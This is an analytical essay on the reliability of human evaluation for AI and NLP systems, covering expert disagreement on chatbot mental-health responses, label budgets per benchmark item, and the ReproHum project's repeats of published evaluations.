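Suppose 100 psychiatrists rate a response that recommends seeing a doctor but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI. Half share A's standard and give it a 4, and half share C's and give it a 2. The average is 3, which on this rubric means a partial disclaimer and slightly over-directive advice, an opinion none of the 100 holds. Another 100 psychiatrists would produce the same average, and so would a response that everyone rated 3. A developer deciding whether to add a reminder needs to know that half the psychiatrists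 require one, which the average doesn't show.

The evidence that the disagreement was a matter of principle is good for boundaries but weaker elsewhere. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. However, differences in harshness alone can make alpha negative. If one psychiatrist always gave a 4, another a 3 and the third a 2, their scores would never move in opposite directions, but alpha would be about −0.5. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports negative alphas for the models its four raters agreed on most, whose behaviour barely changed during the study.

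The harm scores don't fit the explanation well either. Jafari and colleagues say C found the responses the most harmful and the least adequate, because C gave the highest scores for severity (4.73) and likelihood (4.78). But on their rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists used the scales as written, C considered the responses less harmful than the others did. C may have found most of them safe but inadequate.

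Some of the disagreement may also come from the rubric. On the boundaries scale, a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role, while a 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A response with no disclaimer and a sensible referral fits neither description. Expert A seems to have based the score on the referral, and expert C on the missing disclaimer. Scoring disclaimers and referrals separately might have removed much of the disagreement.

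Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, and they warn that long discussions could push experts into conforming. That worry is reasonable, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so they can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement would persist if the psychiatrists rated the same responses again.

A rubric can also settle the disputed question in advance. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, evaluated a benchmark on which a chatbot must remind the user that it is an AI to get the top rating for boundaries. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one, and their alpha was 0.77. The clearer rubric probably helped them agree, although whole conversations and broad categories may also have been easier to rate than single responses on five-point scales.

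All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark. Their agreement shows they could apply its rules consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might think the rules are wrong. The three clinicians judging each response were still not unanimous on a quarter of the ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other.

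### What only shared responses can show

If Jafari and colleagues had used a nested design and given each psychiatrist a different set of 120 responses, C's average for boundaries would still have been far below A's. If they had assigned the responses at random, they could have attributed the gap to C being a harsher judge. But they would not have known that C gave a 2 to nearly everything A scored 4. They also couldn't have told which responses divided the psychiatrists most, because a low score from one person could mean a bad response or an unusual reaction to a good one.

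Having every expert rate every item is expensive, and having them all rate only some of the items is often enough. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, Hallmen and André (2026) describe 85 practice conversations between trainee teachers and people playing parents. Four counselling experts divided the conversations among themselves, with one rating each, but all four also rated the same 24 on a closely related question. The reliability of these shared ratings was 0.53 for a single expert (ICC(2,1)) and 0.82 for the average of all four (ICC(2,k)). These figures give a rough idea of how much each single rating depends on the expert who gave it.

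### How common each view is

A study with only three clinicians can't show how common each view is among clinicians, even if the study is fully crossed. One of the three psychiatrists insisted on an explicit reminder. Jafari and colleagues chose people with different specialties and theoretical backgrounds rather than sampling at random, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with anywhere from 1% to 91% of psychiatrists insisting on it. About half of all random panels of three would also include nobody who held a view shared by a fifth of the profession. Having the same three people rate more responses would not help with either problem.

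There are still good reasons to use small panels. Expert time is scarce and expensive, as Hallmen and André point out. If a psychiatrist needs five minutes per response, 360 responses take 30 hours, and nine psychiatrists would need 270 hours in total. Most laypeople wouldn't recognise a reply that subtly encourages a delusion, though a large, diverse pool of them could show how opinions on safety vary among the public. A developer looking for dangerous responses may need only one expert to spot a serious error.

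Small panels can also be reliable when the question is well defined. The four raters in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* had an ICC(2,1) of 0.82 when they rated how far a model had recognised the problem, but only 0.51 to 0.62 on three other questions about the same material. Three psychiatrists are enough to disprove the claim that professional training and a shared rubric guarantee agreement, because one counterexample is enough. Jafari and colleagues present their study as an existence proof that other panels need to repeat.

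Researchers could find out how common each view is by following a small crossed panel with a short survey. About 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists would be enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share who require a reminder. If each of them rated the ten responses that most divided the panel, the survey would take 1,000 judgements, slightly fewer than the 1,080 that the three psychiatrists made.

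## Labelling a benchmark on a fixed budget: one judgement per item or many

To build a benchmark, people label a set of items, for example by marking comments as abusive or acceptable. Researchers then score systems by how well their answers match the labels. Because annotators make mistakes and disagree, benchmark designers often collect three to five labels per item and keep the majority answer. Two groups of researchers have questioned this habit. One recommends a single label on each of many items, while the other often recommends more than ten labels per item.

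### One label each on more items

Suppose the newspaper is choosing between two programs that flag abusive comments. Program A classifies 85% of comments correctly and program B 80%, but the newspaper doesn't know this. It can pay for 1,500 labels, and each reader who labels a comment is right 80% of the time. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better program.

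In their model, every label comes from a new, randomly chosen annotator, who gives the correct answer with probability q, which is greater than 0.5. Each item gets K labels, where K is odd, and the majority answer becomes the item's test label. The program that matches more test labels wins. An item counts +1 if only the better program matches the test label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 otherwise. With one label per item, the expected score per item is

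**(2q − 1) × d**

where d is the true difference in accuracy. For the newspaper this is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03. Labelling errors shrink A's lead from five points to three, but they don't reverse it.

The table assumes that the two programs make their mistakes independently.

| Labels per comment (K) | Comments (N) | Accuracy of the test label | A's expected lead | Standard error of the lead | Chance that A fails to win |
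|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 80% | 3.0 points | 1.4 points | 1.6% |
| 3 | 500 | 90% | 4.0 points | 2.4 points | 5.4% |
| 5 | 300 | 94% | 4.4 points | 3.1 points | 8.5% |

Majority votes make the labels more accurate, which increases A's expected lead, but the standard error grows by a larger factor because there are fewer comments. Going from one label to three multiplies the expected lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Cutting the number of comments to a third multiplies the standard error by about 1.73.

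Dorner and Hardt needed a stronger argument for the proof. They first used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper limit on the chance that the worse program wins. The limit is lower for single labels, but it could also be looser for one design than for the other, so comparing limits doesn't settle which design is better. Cramér's theorem gives the actual rate at which the chance of error shrinks as the number of items grows. If an item counts +1 with probability x, −1 with probability y and 0 with probability z, this chance shrinks roughly in proportion to

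**(2√(xy) + z)^N**

In the newspaper's case, three more labels reduce it by 0.47% if they go to three new comments, but by only 0.27% if they all go to one. If q were 0.5, the labels would be pure noise and we would learn nothing from either design. Dorner and Hardt show that the advantage of single labels grows steadily as q rises above 0.5.

### Where the proof applies

The theorem also covers programs that tend to make the same mistakes, or that fail on comments people also find hard, but then two conditions must hold. One is that labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better program gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. This condition could fail if the worse program had trained on part of the test set and learned the annotators' mistakes. Adding items might then increase confidence in the wrong result, while taking a majority vote on each item could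 correct it.

The other condition is that items on which annotators are nearly evenly split are not concentrated among those that only the worse program gets right. A majority vote removes few errors on such items, so if they were concentrated there, majority voting would correct labels mainly where that helps the better program, and it could beat single labels.

Dorner and Hardt proved the result only for sufficiently large budgets. They conjecture that it holds for all budgets, and checked this by calculating exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of sample size, label accuracy and program accuracy. Single labels did worse only where both designs were almost certain to pick the right program, and then by about one part in a trillion. They leave open what happens when there are more than two possible labels, or when annotators supply a third label only if the first two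 disagree.

Single labels measure a program's accuracy poorly. With one label per comment, A would score about 71% and B about 68%, instead of 85% and 80%, and labelling more comments would not correct this. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for items that are expensive to obtain. If each comment cost as much as two labels, the newspaper could afford 500 comments with one label or 300 with three, and A would fail to outscore B about 11% of the time either way.

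The assumption that every label comes from a new annotator matters just as much. If one reader labelled all 1,500 comments and considered sarcasm abusive, a program that flagged sarcasm would get credit for it every time. K would still be 1, but the theorem would no longer apply. Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that most of the annotator population would choose. They recommend collecting several labels on a small sample first to check that the instructions and annotators are suitable.

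### Simulating annotators who disagree

People can disagree about whether a comment is toxic without anyone being mistaken. A benchmark can record that disagreement by keeping all the ratings, and score systems by how closely their responses resemble the whole range of human ones. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator for comparing systems in this way. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how many items and ratings a comparison needs.

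The simulation works as follows:

1. Fit a response model to real ratings. One dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, with five people's ratings of how toxic each one is. Homan and colleagues estimated how much the average rating varies between comments and how much ratings vary within a comment. They could then invent new comments with any number of ratings.
2. Generate N items with K human ratings each.
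3. Create an ideal system, A, whose K responses to each item come from the same distribution as the human ratings.
4. Create a worse system, B, by shifting the mean of its responses to each item by a random amount between −ε and +ε, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Score both systems against the human ratings.
6. Mix A's and B's responses to create comparisons with no real difference, and count how often these produce a gap at least as large as the one between A and B. Averaged over many simulated benchmarks, this share is the p-value.

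Researchers with only one real benchmark have to resample it instead of generating new ones. Usually they average each item's ratings and draw items at random with replacement. Homan and colleagues also redraw the ratings within each item, so their test accounts for variation in both items and ratings. Wein and colleagues tried six resampling methods on simulated benchmarks with 1,000 items and five responses per item. When the systems differed slightly (ε = 0.05), methods that used only the first response to each item gave p-values that were off by at least 0.063, more than the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The best result from resampling items and keeping all five responses was off by 0.002.

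### Why 1,000 items needed 25 raters each

Homan and colleagues' main measure was mean absolute error (MAE), the distance between a system's average response to an item and the average human rating, averaged over items. They found that even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item to detect a significant difference, or at least 25,000 judgements in total, far more than most test sets contain.

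Averages of a few ratings are noisy, so with few raters even the ideal system often misses the human average by a wide margin. B misses by only slightly more. While B's shifts are small compared with this noise, A's expected lead on an item is proportional to ε²√K, and the noise in that lead is proportional to 1/√K. Over N items, the ratio of the lead to its standard error is therefore proportional to

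**ε² × K × √N**

Doubling the raters per item helps as much as quadrupling the items, until the averages are precise enough to reveal B's shifts. For the toxicity ratings with ε = 0.05, the lowest total that produced a significant result was 10,000 judgements, from 100 comments with 100 ratings each. By the formula, 1,000 comments would need about 32 ratings each to do as well, which is close to Homan and colleagues' figure.

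They also tried counting wins, the items on which A's average was closer than B's to the human average. They conclude that this measure works better with more items and fewer raters, because small changes in the averages often don't change which system is closer. Their detailed results support this only when the systems differ a lot. With ε = 0.1, counting wins still needed the fewest judgements at 100 raters per item in six of the seven datasets. With ε = 0.2, the best number of raters per item ranged from 1 to 50, while MAE did best with 50 or 100 in all but one dataset.

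### More than ten raters, within 1,000 judgements

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (*Forest vs Tree*, 2026) adapted the simulation to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For each item, they drew the share of people who would choose each label from a distribution fitted to real data. System A answers according to those shares, and System B according to a mixture of those shares and random noise, where ε is the proportion of noise. Their main results use ε = 0.3.

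They varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 judgements and K from 1 to 500. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result and the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. Accuracy compares the most common label from each system with the most common human label. Total variation adds up the differences between the system's and the humans' share of each label.

| What people labelled | Possible labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
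|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) |
| Offensive text | 2 | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) |
| Unsafe chatbot conversations | 3 | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) |
| Point of view in tweets about jobs | 5 | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) |
| Job changes in tweets | 12 | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) |

Pandita, Korn and colleagues conclude that 1,000 judgements or fewer can be enough, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. This is true for total variation, but for accuracy the best number of raters per item was 1 or 2 in four of the five datasets, as Dorner and Hardt would predict. The fifth dataset has 12 possible labels, a case Dorner and Hardt's proof doesn't cover. Korn and Welty say in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, but they too recommend more items when the goal is to match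 the majority vote.

The small budgets for total variation also leave very few items. With 80 raters per item, 500 judgements cover six conversations, and with 240 raters, 250 judgements cover a single tweet. A simulation can detect a difference with so few items because it makes B worse in the same way on every item, but six conversations are too few for choosing a real chatbot. The confidence intervals in *Forest vs Tree* also support using far fewer raters. At the same budgets, the intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item.

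No one has yet tested any of these recommendations on newly collected labels. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plan to collect data to do so.

### Why one study needs 25,000 judgements and the other 1,000

Most of the gap probably comes from how much worse the researchers made system B. Homan and colleagues' own totals fall steeply as the difference grows:

| Fewest judgements for a significant difference in MAE | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
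|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Offensive tweets | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| Amazon reviews | 40,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Hate speech about Brexit | not reached | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The totals fall so fast because ε is squared in the formula for MAE. Halving ε with the same number of raters can therefore take up to 16 times as many items. *Forest vs Tree* reports its main results for ε = 0.3, but the two scales aren't directly comparable, because one measures a shift in average ratings and the other a proportion of random answers.

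The headline figures of 25,000 and 1,000 judgements were also calculated differently. The 25,000 comes from fixing the number of items at 1,000 and calculating how many raters each needs. The 1,000 is the lowest total across many ways of dividing the budget, for whichever measure needed the fewest judgements. A team planning a benchmark should therefore start from the smallest difference it wants to detect. Developers comparing two versions of the same model may be looking for a very small difference, and they could easily miss it with 1,000 judgements.

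### What the judgements are supposed to estimate

Much of the disagreement comes from benchmarks having different purposes. For finding out which system is better on average, more items usually help most, as Steen and Markert found for summaries and Riley and colleagues for translations. The same is broadly true when systems are scored against the majority label, provided that only their ranking matters. Finding the majority label or the range of opinion on a particular item requires many people to judge that item.

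Take a conversation that 60% of people would call unsafe. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.6 × 0.4/K).

| Raters | Standard error of the share | Chance that the majority says "unsafe" (a coin toss settles ties) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 98% |

With five raters, the majority gives the wrong answer nearly a third of the time, and the conversation could look either uncontroversial or safe. Such errors hardly affect a ranking of two systems over 1,000 conversations, because most of them cancel out, but they matter a great deal to someone looking for the conversations that divide people. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on sentence pairs that had 100 labels each. About ten labels per pair gave most of the improvement in predicting the share of labels each answer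 received, but learning which pairs people disagreed about took 20 to 50.

A benchmark can rank systems on how well they predict the range of opinion without collecting many labels per item, if it uses a suitable score such as squared error. Suppose system A correctly predicts that 60% of people will call a conversation unsafe, system B predicts 80%, and only one person labels it. The expected absolute error is 0.48 for A and 0.44 for B, so B wrongly appears better, and adding more conversations like this one would only make that mistake more certain. The expected squared error is 0.24 for A and 0.28 for B, which ranks them correctly. Disagreement between people adds the same amount to both systems' expected squared error, so it cancels when they are compared.

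*Forest vs Tree* and Homan and colleagues used absolute differences for total variation and MAE, which is one reason their results favour many raters. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) instead tried to use some panel members' votes to predict how the panel would label items. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed number of labels across items worked better than concentrating them, and the difference was significant in 14. A second extra label on the same item still helped, but less than the first. On one dataset of emotional speech, the first reduced the prediction error (measured as log loss) by 0.583 and the second by 0.221.

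The simulations probably also exaggerate the value of extra raters because system A is ideal on every item, so B is never truly better. This makes b, the variation between items in how the systems compare, much smaller than usual in the variance formula for comparing systems. With the newspaper's comment filters, A is right and B wrong on 17% of comments, but the reverse is true on 12%. Telling those percentages apart takes many comments, however carefully people label each one.

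In the simulations, each system also gives K responses per item. When K is 1, even the ideal system gives a single answer drawn at random from the range of human answers, so it often disagrees with the human label. Raising K to 100 makes both the human average and the system's average more precise. A developer can run a model 100 times without hiring 100 people, but the simulations don't show how much of the benefit would remain if only the number of model responses increased.

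### Tracking the same people across items

Both studies treat the ratings of different items as independent, as if a new group of people judged each one. Homan and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. In their May 2026 study of multi-level annotator modelling, Pandita and colleagues examined the effect of tracking who gave each rating during resampling.

This requires data in which many people judged the same items and every rating has an annotator's identifier. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected such data for *DICES Dataset* to study how opinions about chatbot safety differ between groups. People tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, and 123 raters in the United States then each judged all 350 resulting conversations. The design is fully crossed, with N = 350 and K = J = 123.

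The raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and other policy violations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 49 from the youngest age group and 27 from the oldest.

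Pandita and colleagues compared three ways of resampling:

- **The same raters throughout.** Draw a set of items and a single set of raters, and use those raters' judgements of all the items. If the draw includes an unusually strict rater, that person's strictness affects every item.
- **New raters for each item.** Draw a set of items, and then draw raters separately for each one. A strict rater affects some items and not others, so the strictness largely averages out.
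- **Batches.** Draw batches of items that the same group of people judged, and then draw items and raters within each batch.

Keeping the same raters throughout is called the pigeonhole bootstrap. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), the data form a table with, for instance, a row for each item and a column for each person. The method draws rows and columns separately and keeps the cells where they meet. No resampling method is exactly right for such data, but according to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), this one tends to overestimate the variance slightly. It is therefore more likely to miss a real difference than to report a false one.

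On DICES, with 5,000 judgements and 40 raters per conversation, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 with new raters for each item and 0.045 with the same raters throughout. Both are below 0.05, so the conclusion would be the same. When the difference between the systems was smaller (ε = 0.2 instead of 0.3), using new raters for each item gave a significant result with 25,000 judgements, but using the same raters didn't even with 50,000.

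When Pandita and colleagues modelled the batches in the toxicity ratings, the number of judgements needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. This fivefold increase is approximate because they tested only budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold. One rating per comment remained the best choice for accuracy even when they modelled the batches.

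For DICES, however, the best number of raters per conversation was 40 when the measure was accuracy, even if the resampling ignored who the raters were. *Forest vs Tree* had found that one rater was best for the same conversations and measure. That study generated labels from a fitted distribution, while the later one resampled the real ratings and added noise to B's answers in a different way. If such changes can move the best K from 1 to 40, researchers shouldn't treat any of these numbers as a rule for their own data.

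Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but their results can't separate its effect from that of having more raters in the study. When the same raters judge every item, the number of raters per item (K) equals the total number of raters (J), so raising K from 1 to 40 also raises J from 1 to 40. Dorner and Hardt's design also has K = 1, but uses a different annotator for every label.

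DICES could help separate the two effects. Because every rater judged every conversation, researchers can simulate almost any allocation by selecting a subset of the judgements. For example, they could compare three people judging all 350 conversations with 104 people judging about ten each, keeping the total number of judgements the same. Few other datasets allow this. None of the datasets in *Who and What?* records which items belonged to the same batch.

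## Repeating published human evaluations: the ReproHum project

Resampling can only reuse existing judgements. Repeating a study with new annotators tests more directly whether its result depends on the annotators. ReproHum, a project funded by a British research council, set out to do this for published evaluations in natural language processing (NLP).

The project planned to have two laboratories repeat each study, at first changing only who did the judging. If the results were close enough, later rounds would also change the number of annotators or the difficulty of the task. The project could then have measured how much each change mattered, but the published studies turned out to be unsuitable for this.

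### From 177 papers to six experiments

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the search for studies to repeat, which covered papers published between 2018 and 2022 at ACL, a leading NLP conference, and in its sister journal.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Mentioned "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 |
| Contained an evaluation that partner laboratories could afford and staff | 116 |
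| Authors replied to an email | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| At least one experiment had no important details missing | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers were repeatable from public information alone. The number of annotators was unclear in 59 papers, about half of them, the type of annotator in 37, and the number of judgements in 15. Very few papers clearly described how they allocated judgements to annotators.

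Writing to the authors recovered only some of the missing details. The 20 papers that remained after this correspondence contained 28 experiments. The number of annotators was still unknown for five of these, and the number of items per annotator varied or was unknown for 11. Often the person who ran the study had been a graduate student who had since moved on and had not kept the files. The authors who replied were probably better organised than those who didn't, so record-keeping in the field as a whole may be worse.

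The last 15 papers contained 20 fully described experiments, and the project chose six. Only one of the six had none of the flaws that Belz and colleagues list. Three kinds of flaw involved the annotators:

- A paper reported equal workloads, but the files showed very unequal ones.
- Researchers applied improvised attention checks to some annotators and not others, and kept the earlier work of people who failed.
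- Researchers combined judgements by choosing a preferred annotator instead of averaging.

The others were wrong figures in the published results, an item count that didn't match the files, and a failed attempt to randomise item order. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, later reported flaws in every experiment the project had selected, including code that loaded the wrong system's outputs. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, cite those flaws and the paper's advice to preregister and pilot studies in their review of 257 papers.

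If annotators saw the wrong outputs in the original experiment, repeating it exactly would reproduce the mistake, but correcting it would mean running a different experiment. ReproHum's new plan was therefore to standardise and correct each experiment, have two laboratories run it, and compare their results with each other. The laboratories still compare their results with the original in their reports.

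### Measuring how close two results are

ReproHum's main measure is a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples, written CV*. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) gives the background to this approach, which comes from metrology, the science of measurement. For one system's scores in n studies,

**adjusted CV = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s/m**

where m is the mean of the scores and s is an unbiased estimate of their standard deviation. With two studies, this works out at 99.7 times the gap between the scores, divided by their mean.

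For example, annotators in one study used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the readability of questions about children's stories. One system scored 4.71 originally and 3.85 in a repeat. The project shifts the scale to start at zero, which gives 3.71 and 2.85. These scores differ by 0.86 and their mean is 3.28, so the adjusted CV is 99.7 × 0.86/3.28, or 26.1. ReproHum's organisers call values up to about 10 good, values from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

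Because the measure divides by the mean, it can be misleading when scores are near zero. If one study finds no errors and another finds one, the adjusted CV is 199.4, the same as if the second had found 13. The measure also depends on which end of the scale is best. In another experiment, where 1 was the better of two ranks, a summariser's average rank was 1.38 in the original study and 1.27 in a repeat, which gives an adjusted CV of 33.7. If 2 had been the better rank, the same judgements would have given 16.2.

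The project also calculates correlations between the two sets of system scores, agreement on individual labels where the data allow it, and the share of system pairs in which the same system ranked higher both times. Unlike stable ranking probability, this share gives partial credit when only some rankings hold, and it ignores whether the original difference was significant. In the children's story study, all three pairwise rankings held despite the medium adjusted CV. The new annotators were stricter with every system, which changed the scores without changing the order.

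### Three people ranking fact-checking explanations

Atanasova and colleagues (2020) built two systems that explain why a claim is true or false. They trained one to write explanations and judge claims at the same time, and the other to do the two tasks separately. Three annotators ranked the systems' explanations and a human-written one by coverage, meaning whether they included all the important points.

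Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated this with three doctoral students, who each ranked the explanations for the same 40 claims. The design was fully crossed (N = 40, K = 3, J = 3), with 120 judgements. The original authors supplied their raw data, which showed that some annotators had judged about 80 claims and others 39, with some answers missing. The ReproHum team also learned that these annotators were colleagues of the authors with experience of similar work.

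Gao and colleagues at Peking University repeated the experiment with three more people. Belz and Thomson (2024) compare the results in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. They add that both teams tried to recalculate the original scores from the raw data, but neither team's results matched the published figures or the other team's.

| Average rank (1 is best) | Original | Loakman and Lin | Gao and colleagues |
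|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1.48 | 1.58 | 2.18 |
| System trained on both tasks together | 1.68 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| System trained separately | 1.89 | 2.03 | 1.93 |

Atanasova and colleagues' main finding, that joint training works better, held in both repeats. But Gao and colleagues' annotators ranked the human explanations last instead of first. According to Belz and Thomson, only one of the three pairwise rankings held in that repeat, compared with all three in the other, and the average adjusted CV was 32.6, compared with 18.5.

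Loakman and Lin attribute the variation in their own results to the small panels. That is plausible for their repeat, but it may not be enough to explain Gao and colleagues' result. Loakman and Lin report each annotator's average ranks, so the human explanations' lead over the jointly trained system can be calculated for six people. It was 0.37, 0.10 and 0.13 in the original study and 0.65, −0.13 and 0.20 in their repeat, with a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.27. In Gao and colleagues' panel the lead was −0.56, about four standard errors below what would be expected from these six. Six people are too few to measure the spread well, but Gao and colleagues' panel may have understood coverage differently, or one of the studies may contain a mistake.

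### Two people checking a translation error detector

Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) built a program that highlights where a machine translation has omitted or added something. Their annotators decided whether each highlighted passage was translated correctly and chose a reason from a list. Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, repeated the English–German part of this evaluation.

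Both studies used two annotators who divided the passages between them, with some overlap. The original pair made 716 and 699 judgements, and the new pair 720 and 702. The original documentation was good, but Plátek and colleagues couldn't run the annotation interface because it depended on software that was no longer available. They could repeat the study only because the original authors had kept a packaged copy. They also found a bug in the original analysis script that dropped some judgements when a sentence had several highlighted passages. The bug affected less than 4% of the data.

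| Share of highlighted passages with | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A real addition | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Any translation error, among suspected additions | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| A real omission | 36.3% | 14.2% |
| Any translation error, among suspected omissions | 39.4% | 22.1% |

The original conclusions roughly held. The program was better at finding omissions than additions, some of the passages it highlighted contained other kinds of error, and differences in sentence structure often caused it to make mistakes. But the gap between omissions and additions shrank from 34 percentage points to 12. A developer considering whether the program was good enough to use could easily have decided differently based on the new figures.

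The repeat's result was far outside the original confidence interval for real omissions, which ran from 32.6% to 40.2%. That interval assumes the passages are independent and doesn't account for having only two annotators.

Most of the gap comes from whether annotators counted trivial omissions as errors. The original pair labelled them errors 107 times and acceptable 25 times, while the new pair labelled them errors 7 times and acceptable 103 times. Both pairs noticed a similar number of trivial omissions but classified them differently, which accounts for about 16 of the 22 percentage points between 36.3% and 14.2%. The guidelines could have prevented this by specifying in a sentence whether a trivial omission is an error.

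The formula gives adjusted CVs of 87 and 56 for the two omission figures. Plátek and colleagues printed the standard deviations, 19.56 and 15.34, instead. Even a careful repeat can therefore contain the kind of reporting error that the project found in the originals. *HumEval'23 Reproduction Report for Paper 0040* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2023) repeated the same evaluation and found only minor differences from the original.

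### Results from many laboratories

The repeats appear in a yearly shared task, in which several teams work on a common set of problems. It was called ReproGen in 2021 and 2022, and Belz and Thomson (2023) report its first year as ReproNLP. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) describe eight new repeats of six experiments and say this edition is probably the last.

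| What annotators judged | Annotators in the repeat | Mean adjusted CV | Pairwise rankings that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning preserved in paraphrases (Steen and Markert) | 120 | 4.8 | 6 of 6 |
| The same (Arvan and Parde) | 120 | 5.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Meaning preserved in restyled sentences | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
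| Overall quality of long-document summaries (Mille and Lorandi) | 4 | 43.5 | 1 of 1 |
| The same (Junker) | 4 | 23.3 | 0 of 1 |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

The two measures can give conflicting results. Of the two repeats of the long-document summary evaluation, the one with scores closer to the original's reversed the ranking, while the other confirmed it.

The last row also depends on how the researchers combined two people's answers. A definition counts as wrong in that row only if both annotators found an error. If one annotator is enough, 78% of definitions from each of the three systems count as wrong in the repeat, so the systems tie. The original figures under that rule were 38%, 52% and 86%.

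Where studies disagreed, Belz and colleagues also gave the task to several language models. The models ranked the systems as the original annotators had for the scientific definitions and the long summaries, but the result for restyled sentences was unclear. This is weak evidence about which panel was unusual, since the models could share a bias with one panel.

Partner laboratories reported 22 repeats in 2024 and 2025 combined. Of the 154 pairwise rankings they checked, 116 (75%) held. This is a modest success rate, since about half would hold by chance, but some of the original differences were too small for anyone to expect them to hold.

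### How much the number of annotators explains

Repeats with more annotators reproduced more of the original pairwise rankings. The ten repeats with at least seven annotators reproduced 87% (54 of 62), compared with 67% (62 of 92) for the 12 with fewer. The pooled results for 2023 to 2025 show a similar pattern, with adjusted CVs below 23 in 13 of the 14 sets of studies with at least seven annotators, but in only three of the 11 with fewer.

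Chance differences between annotators would produce a gap like this even if no laboratory made a mistake. The next table uses the newspaper's variances, 100 articles and three judgements per article. A repeat normally uses the same outputs as the original, so the article term drops out of the formula, leaving only a and e.

| True difference on these articles | Two studies agree on the winner, 3 annotators each | Two studies agree on the winner, 60 annotators each |
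|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 84% | nearly 100% |

Small panels affect scores even more than rankings, because annotators' harshness doesn't cancel out in scores. Suppose annotators' harshness has a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and a system scores 3.5 on average. Harshness alone would then give two otherwise flawless three-person studies an adjusted CV of about 21 on average, which is in the medium band. With 60 people in each study, it would be about 5.

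A small annotator count predicts disagreement between two repeats of an experiment that have the same recorded properties. Belz and Thomson argue that recorded properties can't explain such disagreement, which is true of most properties other than annotator count.

Still, the pooled figures can't show how much of the gap comes from the number of annotators, because they compare different experiments. Large panels usually came from crowdsourcing, where the questions tend to be simple. Seven of the nine sets of studies with an adjusted CV below 11 gave annotators at most three possible answers. One of these, an evaluation of redundancy, had an adjusted CV of 2.8 with only three annotators. In another experiment, well over 100 people counted the facts in a text that the data supported and the facts it contradicted. The adjusted CV was 12 for supported facts and 85 for contradicted ones, so having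 many annotators wasn't enough to make the counts repeatable. Contradicted facts may have been rarer, which would inflate their adjusted CV.

Vague criteria are a separate cause, and the trivial omissions are the clearest example. In another experiment, two annotators counted 79 repetitions in one system's output, while the pair who repeated the study counted 156. The readability question for the children's stories covered "grammarly correct and clear language", which is at least two qualities. More annotators would average out people's different interpretations, but the average would still depend on who they were, and a developer wouldn't know which quality it measured.

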